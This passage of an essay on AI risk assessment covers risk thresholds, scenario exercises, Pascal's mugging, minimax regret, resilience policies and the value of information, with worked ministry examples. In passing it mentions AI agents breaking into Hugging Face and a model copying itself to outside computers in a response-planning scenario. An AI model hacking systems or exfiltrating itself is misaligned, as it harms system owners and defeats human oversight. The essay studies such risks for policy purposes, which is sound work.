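Once a company has an estimate, it can compare the estimate with a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. OpenAI's High and Critical levels instead describe what a model can do.

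Aviation and nuclear regulators have used risk thresholds for decades. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A simple threshold depends only on the size of a risk, so it can lead to poor spending. A plant just under the limit has no reason to take a cheap precaution, while one just over it has to reduce its risk at almost any price. To avoid this, British law requires firms between the two limits to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If the ministry applied that rule and treated a cost above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate,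 it would prepare at any probability above about 1.3% instead of 4%.

Some regulators also give large accidents more weight than expected loss would. Dutch nuclear rules allow a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the acceptable number of expected deaths falls tenfold. A matrix that multiplies its scores does the opposite, giving large accidents less weight than expected loss would.

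Most AI companies don't have thresholds of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies still mainly use what a model can do as a stand-in for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a severity and a probability. The former refinery engineer at MIRI knew of no major AI laboratory that had published an estimate of its residual risk.

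Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set ability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the ability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They worry that a company facing a strict risk limit will produce a low estimate to stay under it. One of their remedies is to have different assessors estimate different steps, so the person judging how easily terrorists could obtain a pathogen doesn't also judge how easily they could release it.

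### Scenario writers and underwriters

Nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing process for imagining such events and estimating their risk. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and starts on another story.

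The model for this is an exercise in terrorism insurance. The US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the government specified the wind direction and the neighbourhoods under the cloud, so an insurer could look up which of its customers were inside the zone.

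Carpenter and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much expected loss an analyst leaves out by counting only past events. Suppose an event happens once a century on average and costs £1 billion, so its expected loss is £10 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of the event without help will, on average, leave out 70% of that loss, or £7 million a year.

Having writers describe the scenarios and underwriters estimate their probabilities is meant to control exaggeration. A writer who has spent weeks on a story about the end of the world may come to find it likely, while a more detached underwriter can put the probability near zero. This benefit depends on Carpenter and colleagues' assumption that underwriters correct more strongly as the claimed disaster grows, which they have not yet tested. If underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the process could make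 an exaggerated estimate look official.

The Atlanta exercise is also a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities, because the insurers mainly had to estimate losses. A scenario is almost certain not to happen exactly as written, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of a whole group of similar events. How broadly they define that group could change the estimate by a factor of 1,000.

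A story needs at least one point where somebody could have acted differently to be useful for prevention. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist asks an AI model for cheap poisons, and monitoring such requests gives the police a chance to intervene. But if writers produced only such stories, the total risk would look too small because disasters that nobody could stop would be missing.

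Carpenter and colleagues also note that writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past events, and that a badly behaved AI system that had read the published stories could choose something not in them. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Unlike a risk matrix, expected value puts no limit on how much a single disaster can count, which exposes it to Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe it, so the stranger raises the offer until the fortune, multiplied by the tiny probability that the promise is true, is worth more than the wallet.

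The ministry could face the same trick. Suppose someone writes to warn it of a different AI disaster, with a one in 10 billion chance of a loss of 10 trillion. The expected loss is 1,000, which is 20 times the expected loss from the speed-up at 5%. If officials accepted these figures, they would deal with that disaster first, and anyone could get to the top of the list by claiming a large enough loss.

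Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if, for any certain benefit, it prefers some gamble with a minuscule chance of a large enough prize. One reply is that a claim should become less believable as it gets bigger. If your probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, someone who promises you a prize gains nothing by promising a bigger one. This reply addresses invented numbers, but not a real mechanism whose probability is small.

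Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But any risk can be divided until every piece is below the cut-off. If each of 10 million people had a one in two million chance of dying from a faulty product, each could ignore it, and five of them would die on average. Capping how bad any outcome can be also causes a problem, because beyond the cap the ministry would pay nothing to make a disaster smaller.

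Carpenter and colleagues warn against giving a single imagined event a massive or infinite loss and then concluding that the risks of AI outweigh any benefit. If the loss is infinite, a probability of one in 10 and a probability of one in a trillion both produce an infinite expected loss, so the calculation no longer depends on the evidence. A planner also has to count any equally remote ways a precaution could cause the disaster.

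A small probability can still deserve attention when people understand how the disaster would happen. MIRI recounts that during the Manhattan Project some physicists feared an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate the danger, but nobody can calculate the chance that a stranger will keep a promise in the same way.

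The objection has little force against the ministry's decision. Preparing is worthwhile at a probability of 4%, and in a large survey of AI researchers the median estimate was 5% for human extinction or something similar, which is far worse than the event the ministry is considering. The objection has more force when a donor hopes that one grant will lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, because nobody can measure whether the grant would do that, have no effect or slightly raise the risk.

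### Why the largest estimates are often wrong

Suppose a funder compares ten projects that are all worth 100, using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 177. The funder picks that project and gets only 100, although no individual estimate was biased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse.

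The curse affects any ranking, including one made with a matrix, but it matters most for items with little evidence. Estimates for these items have the largest errors, so the items appear too often at both ends of the list. An expected-value list may rank an uncertain development too high because somebody guessed a large number and there was little evidence to correct it, whereas a risk matrix may rank the same development too low.

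The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for similar projects, and to pull harder when the evidence is weaker. The funder keeps a share of the distance from the average equal to

variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Suppose projects are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A speculative project has an estimate of 200 with a typical error of 50, and a well-studied one has an estimate of 150 with a typical error of 10.

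| | First estimate | Share kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative project | 200 | 400 ÷ 2,900 = 14% | 114 |
| Well-studied project | 150 | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 140 |

The order reverses, but the correction requires a view of what similar projects are worth, and a project about a new kind of AI danger may have none. A funder who assumes that nothing can be worth much more than 100 will also lower their estimate of the rare project that really is worth 1,000. A sceptic and an enthusiast could both use the formula correctly and keep their original opinions.

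Experts can make a similar error before any ranking starts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that people may overestimate a recent failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger compared with common but less striking ones. This is a reason to collect estimates for less striking risks too, and to use Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's opinion and revise it as test results arrive.

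### Numbers that look too exact

A reader who sees "0.15%" may assume that somebody measured it, while a score of 2 out of 5 looks more like an opinion. Koessler and colleagues say that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the answer they want "with an added veneer of plausibility".

Murray and colleagues reply that precise figures make errors easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and damage stays flat, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm could be defended after almost any result. A published model also lets two experts who disagree about the total check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage per attack. These are good reasons to publish estimates, but they don't make an estimate good enough to act on. When a catastrophe can happen at most once, forecasters also have little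 chance to learn from their mistakes.

An organisation can rely less on exact numbers by working backwards from the decision. The ministry needs to know whether the chance of a speed-up is above 4%, and it can ask its advisers that directly. Whether the chance is 12% or 15% doesn't affect the decision, because preparing is worthwhile at both. If nearly all the advisers put the chance above 4%, their other disagreements don't matter for this choice.

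If half of them say 0.1% and the other half say 10%, the mean of about 5% narrowly favours preparing, but only because the minister gave both groups equal weight. With two-thirds of the weight on the lower figure, the mean would be 3.4% and the ministry would do nothing. The result depends on how much the minister trusts each group, and some critics conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy at all.

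## What can be decided when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

People who disagree about the chance of an event can still agree on a plan if it does acceptably well whoever is right. Planners call such a plan robust. The ministry's preparations for a speed-up in AI research are worth their cost whether the chance of a speed-up is 5% or 50%, so two advisers who hold those views can both support them.

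An adviser who puts the chance at 1% would still object, because the preparations are worthwhile only if the chance is above 4%. This is deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the values.

### Testing one plan against many futures

An ordinary analysis gets experts to agree on probabilities and then ranks the options. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for futures in which the plan fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND, an American research organisation. Sceptics there had long distrusted computer models of war, and in 1982 they challenged the modellers to predict the Falklands conflict while the British fleet was still at sea. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking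 predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps: structure the decision, generate cases, find the scenarios where the plan does badly, and weigh the trade-offs. The ministry's officials and their critics would first agree on a goal, a plan and a list of things they don't know. Suppose the goal is to keep total losses below £600 million if the speed-up comes, and the plan is to spend £20 million on inspectors and emergency rules. Nobody knows how much damage a speed-up would do or how much of that damage the rules would prevent.

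Next, a computer calculates the result for every combination. A real analysis might cover thousands of futures, but nine are enough to show the idea. The table gives total losses in millions of pounds, including the cost of preparing.

| Damage if the ministry does nothing | Rules avert 10% | Rules avert 50% | Rules avert 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 70 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 920 | 520 | 120 |
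| 3,000 | 2,720 | 1,520 | 320 |

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. The plan misses its goal in three futures, with losses of 920, 1,520 and 2,720. It succeeds at every level of damage in the table if the rules avert 90% of the damage, so its weak point is the assumption that the rules will work.

Finally, the officials revise the plan by adding an agreement with AI companies to pause on request. This might cost another 20 and halve any damage the rules don't prevent. The revised plan fails in two futures instead of three, and its worst result falls from 2,720 to 1,390. But it costs 40 instead of 20 if no speed-up comes. The officials can accept that trade-off, revise again or keep the first plan.

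The first plan succeeds in six of the nine futures, but that doesn't give it a two-thirds chance of success, because the analysts chose which futures to test. If they had tested a damage of 300 instead of 3,000 and kept the other two damage values, the plan would have failed in only one future.

Climate analysts can limit this freedom by keeping only the futures that reproduce the historical record. In an early use of the method, they compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they kept 1,611 futures that matched the history of 1950 to 2000 but differed up to tenfold in their emissions by the middle of this century. Combining the tax with the subsidies was the robust choice. An analyst of AI-driven research has only a few years of history to match, so many more futures would pass the test.

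### Choosing by regret

Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in the same situation. If the speed-up comes, the ministry loses 1,000 after doing nothing and 520 after preparing, so doing nothing has a regret of 480. If it doesn't come, preparing has a regret of 20.

| | AI research speeds up | It does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 480 | 0 | 480 |
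| Prepare | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under this rule, which requires no probabilities, the ministry should prepare.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, which looks only at the worst outcome of each option. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the preparations still cost 20 but averted only 30 of the damage. The worst outcome would be a loss of 990 with preparations and 1,000 without, so a maximin planner would prepare. A planner who used minimax regret would not, because the largest regret would be 20 for preparing and 10 for doing nothing.

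Maximin can also make evidence irrelevant. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well the present policy works but knows only a range for how well a new one would work. The bottom of the range is always below the known value, so a maximin planner keeps the present policy whatever the evidence.

Minimax regret is regularly used in climate policy. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers calculated the regret of each candidate policy under several competing models and chose the policy with the lowest maximum regret, which favoured faster cuts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends the same family of rules for AI that surpasses people, but hardly any models exist for testing policies in that case.

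### When the experts give only a range

The ministry's advisers may at least agree that the chance of a speed-up lies between 0.1% and 20%. The minister can then compare each option with the best option at each end of that range.

| | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 20% | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 200 | 80 |
| Prepare | 20.5 | 120 | 19.5 |

At 0.1%, preparing costs 19.5 more than doing nothing. At 20%, doing nothing costs 80 more than preparing. Minimax regret again favours preparing.

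The minimax-regret choice here depends on the midpoint of the range. Preparing gains 500 × p − 20 at a probability of p, so the two regrets are equal when the midpoint is 4%. The midpoint in this case is 10.05%, so the ministry should prepare, just as it would if it believed that was the probability. The same is true of the planner in the voting analysis, whose minimax-regret choice matches that of someone whose best guess is the middle of the range.

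The rule therefore ignores how many advisers hold each view. If nine of them said 0.1% and one said 20%, the mean would be about 2.1% and an expected-value calculation would favour doing nothing, but minimax regret would still favour preparing. If the one worried adviser lowered their estimate to 7%, the midpoint would be 3.55% and minimax regret would favour doing nothing too. Because the most extreme adviser has this much influence, the rule needs some test of who counts as an adviser.

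### Which futures count?

The problem is worse without any range of probabilities. The regrets of £480 million and £20 million are the same whether the chance of a speed-up is one in three or one in a million. At one in a million, the ministry would be spending £20 million to avert an expected loss of £500. With two options and two futures, plain minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the futures as equally likely. A planner who uses it has to decide which futures to include, but their probabilities don't affect the result after that.

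This makes the rule as easy to abuse as an expected-value calculation that accepts tiny chances of vast losses, because anyone who wants the ministry to act only has to describe a bad enough future.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) offers one remedy. It gives each future a weight for how fully it belongs on the list of futures considered, and multiplies each option's regret in that future by the weight. It also includes a residual future for surprises nobody has described. A cautious option then wins if the risky option's weighted regret in the residual future is larger than the cautious option's weighted regret in the known futures.

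If the ministry gives the future without a speed-up a weight of 1 and the speed-up a weight of w, it should prepare when 480 × w is more than 20, or when w is above 1/24. Odds of 1 to 24 are a probability of 4%, the same break-even point as in the expected-value calculation, so the weight works like a probability in this example. A committee may still find the weight easier to agree on, since it can discuss whether a future belongs on the list without claiming to forecast it, but its members will probably disagree about the weight for the same reasons they disagreed about the probability.

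### The scenario planners' grid

Scenario planners also use a grid with two axes, but they rate each trend or event on how uncertain it is, instead of how likely, along with how much it matters. They build their scenarios around the items that are both important and highly uncertain.

| | Fairly certain | Very uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Matters a lot | include it in every scenario | build the scenarios around it |
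| Matters little | leave it out | watch it |

The ministry might expect more companies to use AI in almost any future, so all its scenarios would include this. A speed-up in AI research would go in the top right cell, and so might the question of whether a few companies or many will control the strongest systems. Combining these two uncertainties gives four scenarios, and the ministry can ask how its plan would do in each.

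If scorers didn't know how likely the speed-up was, a risk matrix would give it a low likelihood, and certainty-by-importance screening would drop it. The scenario planners' grid puts the same item at the centre of the analysis because it is uncertain. The grid also separates uncertain events from unlikely ones. A large asteroid strike in the next decade would matter enormously, but it is not very uncertain, because astronomers know it is very improbable.

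The method can also miss important uncertainties. Planners usually pick only two, because three would give eight scenarios, and the committee chooses them by judgement. Lempert's approach identifies them later, by checking which unknowns separate the futures where the plan works from those where it fails. In the ministry's example, it identified how well the emergency rules work, which a committee discussing the future of AI might not have listed.

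Scenarios don't determine how much to spend either. A grid that puts the speed-up at the centre doesn't show whether preparing for it is worth £20 million or £2 billion.

### How strong is the knowledge behind a rating?

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, wants analysts to report the strength of their knowledge beside each rating. Knowledge is weak when an estimate depends on sweeping assumptions, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) quotes Aven as saying that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and replaced by uncertainty.

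This would fix one fault in the hospital's list. Missing allergies and wrong drug names could both have a likelihood of 1, but the managers would mark the first "weak knowledge" and the second "strong knowledge". But managers might read "weak knowledge" as a reason to wait, which would turn the label into another form of certainty-by-importance screening.

Lohn, who is at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposes a version with numbers. An expert divides 100% between the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, the evidence that it won't, and what the expert doesn't know. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. Two experts can give the same probability for entirely different reasons:

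| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% |

Lohn describes one expert who knows a lot and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, and another who knows almost nothing and can rule out almost nothing. Lohn also shows that two groups could have the same evidence for a catastrophe, 0.05%, and still give probabilities of 0.1% and 25% if they differ in the evidence against it and in how much they think they don't know. Lohn would have policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

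Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both say they know nothing about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined certainty is 32%, because each has some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If both instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits the techniques can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities.

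The extra numbers also don't determine what to do. A minister who learns that an adviser's 25% is based on almost no evidence still has to decide whether to spend the £20 million. But the minister would know that the ministry's break-even point of 4% lies between the probability the adviser has evidence for (0.1%) and the highest probability the adviser can't rule out (99.7%).

### The case against AI risk probabilities

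Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They can also calculate it from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids, using the thousands of small impacts they have seen to work out how rare large ones are, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile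 estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 12% among AI experts, and the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters was close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to show that their estimate of a rare disaster is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk run too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

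Their other objection is political. A government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard. This objection is strongest against bans and licences, and weaker against the ministry's preparations, which cost taxpayers a little and restrict nobody until the emergency rules take effect.

### Resilience

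Narayanan and Kapoor develop their alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their main recommendation is resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

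- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, such as research on AI risks, openness rules for developers and technical expertise in government
- direct defences that help in any future, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, through competition, open release of models and several regulators instead of one

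They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. These policies do have regret in the technical sense, because money spent on them could be wasted, like the ministry's 20. But the waste is small, and most of the policies also help with other problems.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reject nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that it depends on a single chokepoint. Open models were by then only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. Downstream defences last longer. Against cyberattacks, they want rewards for people who report flaws, and AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking of dangerous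 materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

They also explain why governments invest so little in resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha, at the University of Amsterdam, finds the same neglect in AI companies' own rules, which concentrate on preventing harm. Even if prevention works 99% of the time, the probability of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is about 63%. Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk.

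Mengesha applies robust decision making by proposing a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find gaps before a crisis. For example, two companies might be relying on the same cloud provider to shut a model down when the provider had no plan to do so. Companies that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

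The parties would have to agree on which scenarios to include, but not on how likely any of them was. Choosing the scenarios would give the panel a great deal of power. Companies may also resist, as Mengesha expects, because published plans limit their freedom to change course.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators have the means to act early and scale up, rules that change quickly with conditions, and risk thresholds suited to systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts.

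### Do these methods hide a probability?

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who makes a decision relies on probabilities, even if they don't write them down. Given the ministry's figures for cost and loss, a minister who refuses to prepare is acting as if the chance of a speed-up were below 4%. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but one that nobody can check. If a policy suits "a range" of estimates, a critic can fairly ask which range.

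They also point out that forecasts can be useful for events with few precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still saying it would not happen. But a war between neighbours has far more precedents than extinction by AI, so this example is better evidence for forecasting in general than for the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects.

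A more serious problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, but by the same principle a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high. Their fourth group of policies fails this test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but still advise governments to pursue it cautiously.

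The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle is meant for dangers whose probabilities nobody can assign. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI and finds that it would justify regulation now because the worst case is so bad.

With invented regrets, it is easy to see how both sides could apply one rule carefully and disagree.

| Future | Regret of spreading AI widely | Regret of restricting it |
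|---|---|---|
| AI stays controllable | 0 | 30 |
| A superintelligent AI is hard to control | 100 | 0 |
| A restricted model leaks and nobody has prepared | 0 | 120 |

Someone who considers only the first future possible will spread AI widely. If they also consider the second possible, restriction becomes the minimax-regret choice, because its largest regret is 30, compared with 100 for spreading AI widely. If they consider all three possible, spreading AI widely becomes the minimax-regret choice again, because the largest regret from restriction rises to 120.

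The dispute is also about which futures are plausible. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make most of the pair's assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant. Someone who believes this will not accept a plan that is robust only across futures without such a loop.

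Narayanan and Kapoor have since come to take a wider range of futures seriously. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI's hacking skills could improve. They now think it plausible that attackers will gain the advantage, and want urgent action. They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

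Resilience did well in this episode because better-defended software is useful whichever side was right about the pace of progress. The assumption that companies would be careful held up poorly, and a stress test like the ministry's might have exposed its weakness. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring how close AI is to automating AI research, to give governments early warning.

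## When is it worth paying to learn first or keep a choice open?

It is worth paying to learn first when a choice is hard to reverse and news that could change it will arrive in time to use. The earlier calculations assumed that the ministry had to decide now whether to spend £20 million preparing for a speed-up in AI research. At a 5% chance of a speed-up, preparing gains £5 million on average. Suppose instead that a £1 million study would show whether the speed-up is coming, so the ministry could spend the £20 million only if it is.

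| | Speed-up (5%) | No speed-up (95%) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare at once | 480 | −20 | 5 |
| Study first | 479 | −1 | 23 |

Studying first does better because it usually saves the 20. The value of information is how much deciding with the information improves the expected result. Here it is 19, before subtracting what the ministry pays for the study, because a free study would raise the gain from 5 to 24.

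An imperfect study can still be worth paying for. If it detected 80% of real speed-ups and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, the ministry would gain 16.3 on average (4% × 480 − 9.5% × 20 − 1). But a study that could not change the decision would be worth nothing. If it could only move the estimated chance of a speed-up from 5% to somewhere between 4.5% and 6%, the ministry would prepare anyway, because preparing is worthwhile at any chance above 4%.

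### Forests and widgets

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open in the case of wild land, where development can be delayed but not undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity can reduce its net benefits and justify restricting it.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Suppose the road is worth 10 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal odds. A planner who uses the forest's average value of 8 builds the road and gains 2 on average. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value builds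 only if it is 0, and gains 5 on average, minus any loss from the delay.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) applied the idea to business. A firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after subtracting the cost of the factory, so the usual rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so being able to wait is worth $86.

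That $86 is the gain from the news minus the loss from the delay. If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, the project would be worth $273 today, $27 less than if it built now. The news therefore adds about $114. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes two measures that economists use for this kind of problem. Here, the quasi-option value used in environmental economics is the $114, and the option value used in investment theory is the $86.

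Sometimes it is better to commit immediately. Pindyck's firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would then be worth more than the option to wait. The same is true if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that one should commit only when the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the information gained.

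Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. According to *Beyond Puts and Calls*, it applies to decisions that are irreversible, can be delayed, and have uncertain outcomes. Making such a decision gives up the option to wait, so the value of that option is part of the cost. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption even over time.

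### When doing nothing is irreversible

Waiting keeps the choice open with the forest and the factory, but with a polluted lake it may remove a choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider an authority that can build a treatment plant now or wait to learn more about the damage. If it builds the plant and finds that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it waits and the trout die out, treating the water later may not bring them back, because another species may have taken their place.

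Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if, once the authority fails to act in it, acting later could never be expected to be worthwhile. In a critical period, the prospect of new information strengthens the case for acting, because only an authority that has acted can use the information. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag, the prospect of new information may favour either acting now or waiting.

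The ministry can't recover the money it spends on inspectors if no speed-up comes, and it can't undo the damage if a speed-up comes before the rules are ready. Suppose the study's results arrive in time in only a share q of cases, and the ministry can do nothing useful in the rest. Studying first then gains 24q − 1, so it beats preparing at once only if q is above one quarter.

The value of q depends on how much warning the ministry gets and how fast it can act. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be any length from zero to 12 months.

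| Time needed to prepare | Share of cases in time | Gain from studying first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 17 |
| 6 months | 50% | 11 |
| 9 months | 25% | 5 |
| 11 months | 8% | 1 |

A ministry that needs 11 months to act should prepare at once and gain £5 million. If a new law let it act within six months, studying first would gain £11 million, so the law would be worth passing if it cost less than the £6 million difference. The law would give the ministry time to use the warning, though it would prevent no damage by itself.

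### Why a score cannot show what a study is worth

As the speed-up becomes more probable, its likelihood-and-impact score never falls, but the value of studying it rises and then falls. The figures below assume that the results always arrive in time.

| Chance of a speed-up | Best gain without the study | Gain with the study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
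| 4% | 0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| 50% | 230 | 239 | 9 |
| 98% | 470 | 469.4 | −0.6 |

The study is worth most at 4%, where the ministry is indifferent between preparing and doing nothing. It isn't worth buying at 0.1%, where the ministry would almost certainly learn that it needn't prepare, or at 98%, where it should simply prepare. The British National Risk Register puts 2% and 4% in the same band, although the study is worth more than twice as much at 4%.

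A single likelihood score also hides disagreement that a study could settle. In the earlier example, half the advisers said 1% and half said 9%. If the ministry could find out which group was right before deciding, it would prepare only if the answer was 9%, and would gain 12.5 on average instead of 5. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, proves a more general result. Spreading the possible outcomes further apart around the same average doesn't change the value of committing at once. It never lowers the value of waiting or running a pilot, and raises it when what the firm learns could change its decision.

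An organisation deciding what to study needs to ask which answers would change its plans, how much they would cost to get, and how soon they would come. Likelihood and impact ratings don't provide this information.

### Small grants as options

Some information is available only if somebody pays for it. For example, nobody will find out whether an untried safety method works just by waiting, so a funder may have to make a small grant to test it.

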